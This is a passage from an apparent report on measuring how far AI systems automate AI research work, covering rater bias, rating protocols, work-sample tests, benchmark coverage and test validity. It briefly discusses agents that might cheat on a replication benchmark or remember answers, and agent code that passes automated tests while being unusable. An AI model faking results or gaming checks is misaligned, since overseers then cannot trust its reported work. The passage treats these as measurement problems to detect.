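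The purpose of a rating may also affect how well raters agree. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* covers 219 estimates of how well supervisors agree about their workers' overall performance, with an average reliability of 0.56. Reliability was 0.61 when researchers had collected the ratings for a study, but 0.45 when employers had collected them for administrative decisions. Only 18 of the estimates were administrative, and judging a worker differs from judging how far a task is automated. But a rating that could trigger expensive safeguards seems more like an administrative rating than a research one, so a rehearsal with nothing at stake may not show how raters will behave when their ratings have consequences.

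In 1997 Frederick Morgeson and Michael Campion listed 16 possible sources of inaccuracy in job analysis. The social ones include conforming to a group, making less effort because others are also rating, and trying to make a good impression. The cognitive ones include having too much or too little information, carelessness, and letting an overall impression influence each separate rating (the halo effect).

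Staff at an AI company can misjudge how far their own tasks are automated. An engineer who has just been amazed by a new model may rate it highly on tasks it has barely affected. People may also want to look like skilled users of AI, or may prefer to think their own judgement is still essential, so their ratings could be too high or too low. Outside experts have less personal stake in the ratings but often have too little information. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Their access was unusually good but still limited.

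Even without social pressure, several AI judges that can see each other's ratings may converge on the first one. An AI judge's rating also depends completely on what the evidence-gathering agent includes. If that agent collects ten examples of Claude succeeding but misses the afternoon an engineer spent repairing the result, even an impartial judge will give too high a level. A company that trains the judge, the evidence-gathering agent and the system being rated has to show that they don't share a bias in Claude's favor. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, lists what outsiders would need to verify the index: a common method, and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model.

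In a field experiment published in 2004, Morgeson and colleagues tested whether people inflate their answers about their jobs to present themselves well. They gave job holders statements that described the same work either as a task or as an ability, such as "record information" or "ability to record information". People claimed more of the abilities than of the tasks, mainly by claiming abilities that weren't essential to the job. Abilities are easier to exaggerate because a person either did a task or didn't.

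Questions used to rate AI should be about recent work rather than what a system can do. Asking "Can Claude debug training code?" tends to produce a general impression, while the answer to "In the last five bugs you dealt with, who found the cause?" can be checked against the logs. The wording could also affect outside experts, particularly those with a public position on how fast AI is advancing. A company can test whether it affects an AI judge by giving the judge the same evidence with each wording, starting afresh each time, and comparing the levels.

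Staff are likely to overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) was more critical of an earlier survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed them, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

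In a separate survey, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with 1.3 times a year before. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group studied. METR suspects they were thinking of its past findings that people's perceived gains from AI differ from their actual gains. If so, showing raters evidence of earlier errors before they begin might make them more careful. These surveys asked about productivity rather than automation levels, but the raters are much the same, and so is the temptation to overestimate AI's effect.

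A task inventory can run to hundreds of items, and some people get careless and stop reading. To catch them, job analysts include bogus tasks, which sound plausible but which nobody in the job does. Samuel Green and Thomas Stutzman used such items in 1986 to help decide whose answers to trust. In 1995 David Pine put five in an inventory for prison officers, and nearly half of the officers said they did at least one of them. Some may have misread the item or interpreted it generously rather than been lazy, but anyone who claims a bogus task has other answers that need checking.

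The bogus-task check works on staff without any change. For an AI company, a bogus task might be "recalibrates the archive index before each training run", if no such index exists. Outside experts could fail the check because they don't know the company, so they need the option to answer "no evidence".

AI judges don't become less attentive after 300 items, but they can give a confident rating based on almost no evidence. It is best to test the evidence-gathering agent and the judge separately. The company can ask the evidence-gathering agent for evidence about a made-up task and see whether it reports finding none or returns something vaguely similar. It can give the judge prepared files whose correct automation level is known, such as a log in which a human rejected everything the AI wrote.

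*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) did something comparable for a different kind of AI checker, measuring how many known errors in economic policy papers AI systems could find. The best systems found about 30 percent in early 2025, about five in six by February 2026, and 99 percent in July 2026. These results are a good reason to take AI judges seriously, but a checker must also avoid false alarms, since one that called every sentence an error would find every error. The 99 percent also comes from papers with a single error each, and the study measured false alarms with a different model. A company testing its judge should therefore plant some cases where AI did less of the task than the obvious rating implies and others where it did more than it appears to have done.

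### Nine raters at a Chinese laboratory

A much smaller exercise avoided some of these problems and ran into others. *ZGCM-1* (2026), by a team at Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes a small open model that the team built with help from AI agents. Nine core contributors each rated 11 categories of work for AI autonomy, making 99 ratings. The scale has five levels:

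| Level | AI's part in the work |
|---|---|
| L1 | Helps with individual steps while humans direct and do the work |
| L2 | Carries out procedures that humans have specified, while humans handle exceptions |
| L3 | Manages routine work and adapts to problems, but needs approval for important decisions |
| L4 | Plans, carries out and improves the work within goals and limits that humans set |
| L5 | Also chooses research goals and coordinates work across stages without routine human direction |

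The team then agreed on a level for each category. It rated experimentation, monitoring and deployment engineering (getting the finished model running for users) at L4. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms depended more on human judgement. This matches Anthropic's report that its models are much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing goals.

Epoch AI's ratings can't be compared with Anthropic's, though both scales run up to 5. An agent that watches training runs without help would get a 5 on Epoch AI's scale but only L4 on Anthropic's, because humans still decide what the runs are for. "No task at level 5" would therefore mean different things in the two reports.

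The team published all the individual ratings, so anyone can work out how well the nine raters agreed. Nine raters give 36 pairs to compare in each category, or 396 in total. The averages are less useful because they can hide disagreement about what happened. If five people choose L2 and four choose L5, the average is 3.3, a level that nobody chose. The team also warns that small differences between averages mean little, because the levels are ranked but the steps between them may not be equal.

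Morgeson and Campion's list is quite relevant here. The raters had built the workflow they were rating and were about to present it in a paper as one of the project's achievements. They settled the final levels by consensus, so senior or confident members may have had more influence. Each person also rated all 11 categories, and someone who spent the project cleaning data may have known little about deployment. Publishing the individual ratings partly makes up for this, because readers can compare them with the consensus.

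### A rating protocol

Suppose the imaginary company has listed 60 tasks for its junior researchers. It should rate actual pieces of work, so it draws ten recent examples of each task at random, or 600 in all. Diaries supply examples that are missing from the logs.

For each example, the people who did the work should report who chose the approach, how often someone corrected the AI, and how many minutes of human time the work took. Trained raters who don't work on that team should then assign the levels, and at least half of them should come from outside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in how tests of AI go wrong, and should neither hold shares in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. The same conditions make sense for raters.

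The number of raters depends on how well they agree, which the company can find out from a trial with 60 examples. If the average correlation between two raters is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is given by the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

When *r* is 0.5, four raters give a reliability of 0.8. When *r* is 0.3, the company needs nine. If the trial gives 0.2, the company would need 16 raters, and rewriting the definitions of the levels first would be better. The formula assumes that raters make separate mistakes, so extra raters won't remove a bias that all of them share.

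AI judges can rate all 600 examples. The company should use models from at least two developers, and have the human raters independently rate a random 200. If four people each rate all 200 at ten minutes per example, the work would take about 133 hours in total, or 17 working days. If they put 26 percent of the 200 at level 4, the margin of error from sampling would be about six percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell a quarter from a half, but not to detect a small change from one month to the next.

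Every rater should see the same file for each example: the original request, the log of what the AI and the humans did, the corrections and the final result. The file should leave out the date, the name of the model and everyone else's ratings. Raters can answer "not enough evidence", and the company mixes in 20 bogus tasks and 20 examples with known levels. Raters work alone first. If they then discuss their disagreements, the company keeps both sets of ratings so that it can check for a shift towards the most senior person's opinion.

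The company should publish:

- the instructions, the definitions of the levels and the number of raters and examples
- the share of work at each level for every task category, with each task weighted by the time it takes
- any line of research in which AI leads every task
- the full cross-table of human and AI ratings, with raw agreement, the agreement expected by chance, and kappa
- how each group of raters did on the planted items, and how often they answered "not enough evidence"

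Some of the evidence will be confidential. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped competitors. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. A company that withholds its examples can publish a similar table and let outside raters confirm that the published totals match the full data.

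Each file should also record why a human took part. The system may have been unable to finish the task, company policy may require someone to approve it, or the engineer may have preferred to do it. All three can lead to the same level, because the scale describes how people currently use AI, while a threshold concerns what the system could do. If the reason was policy or preference, the company can find out whether the system could do the task alone only by letting it try.

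## Testing AI on samples of the work

A company can test whether a system could do a task alone by giving it the task under fixed conditions and scoring the result. Psychologists call this kind of test a work sample. A typing test is a familiar example, and a test for a research engineer might be to fix a broken training script in an afternoon.

### Signs and samples

In 1968 the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell distinguished two ways of using a test. An employer can treat the result as a sign of an underlying quality, such as intelligence, and assume that it will help on the job. Or the employer can use the test to collect a sample of the behaviour that the job requires. Wernimont and Campbell thought employers relied too much on signs. They preferred samples because people tend to behave much as they have in similar situations before.

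In the earlier example of two AI systems, the 50-question quiz was a sign and the 20 experiments were a sample. Signs are especially risky with AI because they rely on a human background that AI lacks.

The same test can be a sample of one job and only a sign for another. MLE-bench, a 2024 benchmark from OpenAI, consists of past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. It is a sample of a Kaggle competitor's work, but closer to a sign for a research engineer's job, because research engineers rarely start with a prepared dataset and a scoreboard.

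### Drawing the tasks

A work sample should represent the job, so the assessor draws items in proportion to the work. Suppose the imaginary company wants 60 items, and its diaries show how junior researchers divide their time among Epoch AI's six categories:

| Category | Share of time | Items in proportion | Items with a minimum of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 5% | 3 | 8 |
| Design | 15% | 9 | 9 |
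| Build | 35% | 21 | 17 |
| Run | 20% | 12 | 10 |
| Analyse | 15% | 9 | 8 |
| Communicate | 10% | 6 | 8 |

Three items on deciding are too few, because a system that makes the right decision half the time would get all three right one time in eight. It would get eight out of eight only one time in 256. If the company uses the last column, any overall score should weight each category by its share of time, so that the extra items don't give it too much weight. The company should also reserve places for rare but very important tasks, such as deciding whether to stop a large training run.

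Within each category, the company draws past tasks at random from its project records. It will have to reject some, perhaps because nobody knows what the right result was. The rejected tasks are probably the messier ones, so the company should record every rejection and the reason. If it rejects 40 of the first 100 tasks because nobody can score them, the test represents at most 60 percent of the work.

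Most benchmark designers choose tasks differently. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 long tasks, 39 of them in science and machine learning. The recorded human effort averages 57.2 hours a task and reaches 320 hours. Its designers looked for tasks where no current agent could reach the top score and an agent could keep improving through feedback. They left out tasks whose difficulty is mainly visual. These rules suit their purpose of studying how agents learn during a task, but tasks chosen this way don't represent any particular job.

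### Fixing the conditions

The system should get what a junior researcher would have, including data, documentation, computing power and a deadline. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) specifies such conditions in detail for Replica, a collection of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. For each task, an agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has to reproduce the figure by running the experiment. The agent has 60 minutes, a seventh of a high-end AI chip and internet access. If the full experiment won't fit within these limits, the agent has to devise a faithful smaller version.

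The time limit can decide who does better. In 2024 Wijk, Lin and colleagues, in *RE-Bench*, compared AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours in total. Those models are long out of date, but the effect of the time limit remains. In *EdgeBench*, the average score across many tasks rises with working time along an S-shaped curve:

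score after *t* hours = *S* ÷ (1 + (*m* ÷ *t*)^*β*)

Here *S* is the highest score the system would eventually reach, *m* is the number of hours it needs to get halfway there, and *β* sets how steep the curve is. With invented values of *S* = 60, *m* = 4 and *β* = 1, a system scores 20 after two hours, 45 after 12 hours and about 57 after 72 hours. A company that stopped this test after two hours would greatly underestimate the system. The imaginary company's specification allows the system as much time for a project as the human hire, so the test should allow that much time too.

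The feedback an AI system gets during a test should also match the feedback it would get in the job. EdgeBench agents can submit unfinished work during a run and receive a score or diagnosis from a hidden judge. Junior researchers get comments from colleagues but rarely a score against the right answer, so a system that depends on such scores may do worse in the job.

### Writing the scoring rules

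The assessor should write the scoring rules before seeing any answers. For a junior job, a reasonable rule is to pass work that a supervisor would accept after the usual amount of correction. Automatic checks take less effort but can pass work that isn't good enough. METR (2025) gave AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects could not easily use as it was, because it lacked tests, was poorly formatted or was low quality.

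Research results usually need a marking scheme. In Replica, an AI judge gives each attempt a score from 0 to 1 on five points:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether the agent followed its instructions and didn't cheat

Falck and colleagues compared the judge's scores with 117 rankings by 20 people who had or were studying for PhDs, and found that the scores agreed with the rankings. However, the judge averages five scores, so an agent that cheats but gets full marks on the other four can still get 0.8. That may be acceptable for training an agent, but when deciding whether AI has reached the threshold, cheating should fail the whole item, because the company would not keep a researcher who faked results.

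Longer projects are harder to score. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents take projects from an idea to a finished paper. The study concludes that an automated reviewer can't be trusted on its own. A second kind of review, which also covered the projects' underlying files, revealed three ways the work failed.

### Getting human results

As with the judgement items, the company should give the whole test to its own junior researchers. An item that none of them can do may be faulty or harder than the job requires.

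Human results from elsewhere are often a poor substitute for testing people under the same conditions as the AI. MLE-bench awards agents medals based on Kaggle's rules, so in a competition with 1,000 teams or more, an agent wins a medal if it would have finished in the top 10 percent. But *When Agents Train Algorithms*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that the medal rates of agents and humans can't be compared, because MLE-bench awards medals in every competition and Kaggle does not. Human competitors also often have weeks or months to work on their entries.

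Collecting human results takes a lot of time. One person would need nearly 7,700 hours to attempt every EdgeBench task at the recorded average. The imaginary company's smaller test would take 720 hours if two juniors attempted each of its 60 items and each attempt took six hours on average. Split among 12 juniors, that is seven and a half working days each. The company should include its weaker juniors, because the specification refers to the weakest acceptable hire.

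It also has to decide whether the juniors may use AI. If they use the latest agents, the test compares AI with a human who has AI, a much stricter standard than the threshold. The specification describes the job as it was on 1 January 2025, so the juniors should have the tools that were available then. Some may be out of practice at working without newer tools, and should get a few days to readjust before the test.

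### Lawshe's content validity ratio

Before using the items, the company can ask people who know the job whether each one belongs in the test. Evidence that the content of a test matches the content of the job is called content validity. The psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a simple measure of it in 1975. Each member of a panel marks an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If *n* of *N* experts call it essential, then:

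content validity ratio = (*n* − *N*/2) ÷ (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. If eight out of ten engineers call an item essential, the ratio is (8 − 5) ÷ 5 = 0.6.

Lawshe also published critical values, the lowest ratios unlikely to occur by chance. For ten experts the value is 0.62, so an item with eight votes, a ratio of 0.6, just fails. Later researchers could not fully reproduce the table, and their replacements differ. In 2012 Robert Wilson and colleagues used an approximation and got 0.52 for ten experts, so eight votes would pass. In 2014 Colin Ayre and Andrew Scally used exact probabilities and got 0.80, which takes nine votes.

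If each of the ten experts voted by tossing a coin, eight or more would call the item essential 5.5 percent of the time, and nine or more would 1.1 percent of the time. The usual limit is 5 percent, so eight votes are narrowly too few and nine are enough. Lawshe's cutoff of 0.62 leads to the same decision as a cutoff of 0.80, because with ten experts the ratio can be 0.6 or 0.8 but nothing in between.

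An item that fails this way may still be a good one. If 16 of 20 experts call it essential, the ratio is still 0.6, but the item passes because 15 votes are enough with a panel of that size. The company should therefore use a panel of about 20, or discuss items that get eight votes out of ten rather than drop them.

A more serious limit of the ratio is that the panel judges only the items it is given, so a test of 30 coding tasks could get a perfect ratio on every item and still miss most of the job. The company has to ask the panel separately what is missing and compare the test with the task list.

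### Where expert agreement is not enough

The US government's Uniform Guidelines of 1978 limited how employers could use content evidence to defend a test. An employer could use it for a test that was a representative sample of observable work, but could not rely mainly on it for a test of traits that someone has to infer, such as intelligence, common sense and judgement. The less the test resembled the work in its content, setting or product, the more the employer needed other evidence. The Justice Department now considers the Guidelines unlawful, but the reasoning behind these limits doesn't depend on the Guidelines' legal status.

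Judgement is one of the qualities people most want to measure in AI researchers, human or artificial. A panel can reasonably confirm that the job includes deciding whether to stop a training run based on its logs, because people can observe that decision. But even if all ten members think a set of puzzles measures "research taste", the company would still have to show separately that systems with higher scores make better research decisions.

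The Guidelines also excluded knowledge and skills that employees would learn on the job. This is another reason to give an AI system any missing context, such as the team's documentation, before the test begins.

### What AI research benchmarks cover

Building a test like this takes months, so an assessor will want to know how much of the job existing benchmarks cover. RE-Bench and MLE-bench date from 2024. PaperBench, from 2025, asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. Companies have continued to use smaller versions of these tests. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 30 MLE-bench competitions and ten PaperBench papers. With only 30 pass-or-fail items, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

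METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, originally drew on RE-Bench and other sets of tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of these tasks took human contractors eight hours or less. In January, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes, so the set already had few harder tasks left for testing models. METR has since extended the set, and its latest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks are much longer, and some are more open-ended and require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

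In the table below, "yes" means a test's score depends on the main kinds of work in the category, and "partly" means it depends on some of them or on a simplified version. The entries are judgements based on each test's design.

| Test | Decide | Design | Build | Run | Analyse | Communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| METR's original time-horizon tasks, including RE-Bench | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
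| PaperBench | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Replica | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| EdgeBench, science and machine learning | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| METR's newer judgement tasks | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Choosing the better of two research ideas (Wen and colleagues) | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Idea-to-paper projects in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

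"Build" is the only category that most of the tests cover well, and in the imaginary company it takes 35 percent of a junior's time. Every "partly" under "run" means the agent runs its own small experiments. None of the tests has an agent look after a two-week training run on thousands of chips. Only the idea-to-paper projects test any communication, and writing a paper is very different from persuading a colleague to abandon a bad experiment. Those projects cover the most categories but are also the hardest to score.

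Recent results are strongest where software can check the answer. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on one task, training a small language model faster, and on information from Anthropic. METR rightly limited its conclusion to verifiable tasks, given such a narrow sample. On Replica, Falck and colleagues trained a small model, Faraday, to direct OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. Faraday did better than GPT-5.5 alone and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60 percent of tasks from fields outside its training. It had learned to plan and check experiments, so part of what GPT-5.5 lacked was scientific method rather than coding skill.

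Results are weaker on open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The result would be easier to interpret with the share of human designs that the same staff find useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can automate AI research yet, and the early answer in Owen (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, is no. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also reports that leading agents perform poorly, but leaves open whether this would delay the automation of research.

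The best evidence on choosing what to study comes from another field, political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also cite analyses in which AI's judgement about experiments already exceeds that of human experts, so whether AI matches experts may depend on how a test defines judgement. Choosing better questions than a leading professor is also far more than an entry-level job requires.

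### OpenAI's sample of real work

A company can avoid writing test items by studying the work its researchers already give to AI. For its September 2026 report, OpenAI sorted tasks from its researchers' sessions with coding agents by the estimated time a human would need, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human help.

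OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories. Use grew in every category between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a very small share.

In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, with an updated method. This time it estimated how often agents succeeded without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

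| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. An average over all tasks would hide this gap. The real tasks also provide evidence about monitoring, which the benchmarks barely test.

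The success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. In the September analysis, OpenAI included successes that needed human help and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks. They complete 30 alone and 40 with help, fail at 20, and leave 10 with an uncertain outcome. All of these success rates are correct:

| Definition | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
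| With or without help, leaving out uncertain outcomes | 70 of 90 | 78% |
| Without help, leaving out uncertain outcomes | 30 of 90 | 33% |
| Without help, counting uncertain outcomes as failures | 30 of 100 | 30% |

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably favours tasks with a clear answer, since it is hard to tell whether an agent chose the right direction for a project. The number of interventions is also only a rough measure of supervision, because telling an agent to carry on takes seconds and correcting its plan may take an hour, yet each counts as one intervention.

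The classifier needs the same checks as an AI judge that rates automation levels. Researchers may also dislike work that the classifier labels a success. OpenAI's interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

### The selection problem

Researchers tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to do well, so the success rate on delegated tasks is likely to be higher than it would be on the whole job. Suppose a team delegates 60 of its 100 tasks, and agents complete 46 percent of the 60. If agents could do only 10 percent of the other 40, they could do about 32 percent of the team's tasks.

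The trend also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed these choices, so better agents and better choices could both have raised the success rate. Suppose agents succeeded at 60 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of the rest throughout the period. For the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks to rise from 13 to 35 percent, the routine share of those tasks would have to rise from 6 to 50 percent. Such a large shift in seven months seems unlikely. OpenAI's September report also described researchers delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, which would tend to lower the success rate. Agents have probably improved, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

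The company could solve this problem by picking 100 tasks at random from everything its junior researchers are due to do over one month. A junior would do each task as usual, and an agent would do the same task in a secured copy of the network, where mistakes do no damage. Supervisors would then score both results without knowing which was the agent's. The juniors' work would also supply the human results that a work sample needs. If the agent completes 40 of the 100 tasks, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

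METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that used random assignment to compare how much two AI models help people. Every participant had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, and METR randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Participants could not choose the task or the model, so their choices don't explain the difference. However, the pilot covered only one task and did not test what AI can do alone.

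### Choosing between constructed tests and real work

| | Constructed test | Sample of real work |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Tasks that someone has managed to turn into items, mostly in "build" | Whatever researchers delegate, including monitoring, but little high-level planning |
| Control | Every candidate gets the same tasks, tools and time | Tasks, tools and human help change from month to month |
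| Secrecy | Outsiders can inspect published items, but models may learn the answers | The tasks are new to the model, but outsiders can rarely see them |
| Cost | High at the start, especially for human results, then low for each new model | Low where logs exist, but people must check the classifier's judgements |

Replica uses well-known papers and gives agents internet access, so an agent might find the missing figure online or remember it from training. The judge checks the agent's log for cheating, but the log wouldn't show that the agent had remembered the figure. EdgeBench released only 51 of its 134 tasks, which keeps the rest useful for longer. When AI is tested on a company's real work, outsiders usually have to trust the company's summary. Even access to the evidence may not settle the matter, since METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several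 plausible interpretations.

The imaginary company should use both methods. The 60 fixed items let it compare each new model with the last one and with its junior researchers before giving the model real work. The random month is slower, but it includes the tasks the company rejected from the fixed set because nobody could turn them into items. If a system passes 80 percent of the fixed items but completes only 40 percent of the random tasks, the company should look first at those rejected tasks. Supervisors can judge many of them case by case, even without an answer key.

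## Whether test results carry over to the job

A system that passes 80 percent of the imaginary company's 60 items has shown that it can do similar tasks. The company needs to know whether the system could hold a junior researcher's position for six months. Content validity, the match between the test and the job, makes it more plausible that the system could, but doesn't demonstrate it.

Employers have the same problem with human applicants. To see how well a test predicts job performance, psychologists give it to a group of people, measure how well they do the job, and calculate the correlation. They call the result predictive validity when they test applicants first and measure performance later. Many studies test current employees instead, because that is quicker.

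### Work samples and job performance

For about 20 years, the standard figure for the correlation between work sample scores and job performance was 0.54, the highest of any common hiring method. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) found that some of the older evidence was poor. An influential early review had counted written knowledge tests as work samples, and some studies had compared only the best and worst thirds of workers, which inflates a correlation. After removing such cases, Roth and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26.

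That figure is a little too low, because supervisors' ratings of performance contain random error, which weakens the measured relationship. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the figure by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, 0.26 becomes 0.34. Some of the studies used more reliable measures, such as output, so the corrected average was 0.33.

A second correction, for range restriction, is more controversial. Suppose an employer hires only applicants who score in the top half on a test. The hired applicants' scores vary less than all applicants' scores (their standard deviation is about 60 percent as large), so the test seems to predict job performance less well than it would among all applicants. Researchers used to raise their estimates a great deal to correct for this.

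Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that most of these corrections were too large. The corrections came from studies where the employer had used the test to choose staff, but researchers also applied them to studies of current employees, who had nearly always been hired in some other way. If the old hiring method correlates at 0.5 or less with the new test, and the employer took more than one applicant in ten, the standard deviation of test scores among those hired is at least 90 percent of what it was among all applicants. Without the large corrections, the estimate for tests of general mental ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions, had the highest estimate, at 0.42.

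Critics replied that studies of applicants and of employees find similar correlations, so range restriction must affect both. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett and colleagues answered that this comparison combines applicant studies in which the employer used the test scores with those in which it ignored them. In an older review that separated the two, ability tests correlated with performance at 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 among applicants when the employer ignored the scores, and 0.26 when the employer used them. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) also supports their position. In data from two large financial companies, it found no significant difference between employees and applicants, and the usual correction would probably have overestimated the test's validity.

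The dispute hardly matters for work samples. Of Roth and colleagues' 54 studies, 53 tested current employees, and neither they nor Sackett and colleagues corrected for range restriction. Correcting for even the strongest average restriction that Sackett and colleagues consider plausible would raise the validity only from 0.33 to about 0.37. Validity varies more than that between studies. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 0.09, so about 80 percent of work samples should have a validity between 0.21 and 0.45.

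### What 0.33 means for one decision

A correlation of 0.33 means that test scores account for about 11 percent of the variation in job performance. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, and an employer picks two applicants at random, the one with the higher score will be the better worker about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

A threshold call is closer to asking whether one candidate is good enough. Suppose a fifth of all applicants would turn out to be unacceptable if hired:

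| Test score | Chance of being acceptable |
|---|---|
| Better than 16% of applicants | 71% |
| Average | 81% |
| Better than 84% of applicants | 89% |
| Better than 98% of applicants | 94% |

An employer who hires hundreds of people gains a lot from these differences, because the errors average out. Of 100 people hired with high scores, about 11 will disappoint. A company that decides about one AI system doesn't get that benefit, because if the system's test score was misleading, every copy will have the same weakness.

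Nobody seems to have calculated a comparable figure for AI systems in research jobs, and it would be hard to do because a company might have test scores and job results for only eight models. With so few, a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.94.

The choice of models would also affect the result. Test scores and usefulness have both risen enormously since 2020, so almost any test would correlate with usefulness across all the models released since then. Comparing only the best and worst thirds of workers inflates a correlation in the same way. The company has to judge the latest model and can compare it only with a few others that are nearly as good. Among those, the correlation could be far weaker.

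### Measuring performance on the job

All these correlations depend on the criterion, the measure of job performance that researchers compare test scores with. A criterion is deficient if it omits part of the job and contaminated if it includes something that isn't part of the job. Suppose a company judges junior researchers by how many experiments they finish. The count is deficient because it ignores whether the results were correct. It is also contaminated, because someone on a team with more computing power will finish more experiments.

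Most of what psychologists know about hiring tests is based on supervisors' ratings, which Sackett and colleagues accept may be deficient. Ratings can also be contaminated by knowledge of the test results. In six results that Roth and colleagues analysed separately, the people who judged performance had also given the test or knew the scores. The average correlation between test scores and performance ratings was 0.69 in these cases, compared with 0.26 in the uncontaminated studies. At an AI company, a new model's benchmark results could easily influence supervisors' ratings in the same way, so supervisors should judge its work without knowing which model did it.

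The best evidence of a deficient criterion in AI testing comes from software, where benchmarks usually count code as correct if it passes automated tests. An August 2025 study by METR shows how misleading this can be. METR gave 18 software tasks, which had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average, to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent could not see the tests, which the developers had written for their own solutions.

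The agent's code passed all the tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts by hand, and none was ready to merge into the project's shared code. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time a person took to do the whole task.

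This small study tested a model that is nearly two years old, using a basic agent setup. The projects also had unusually high standards. METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Four people who maintain three of those projects reviewed 296 pieces of AI code from five models, without being told whether a human or an AI wrote each one.

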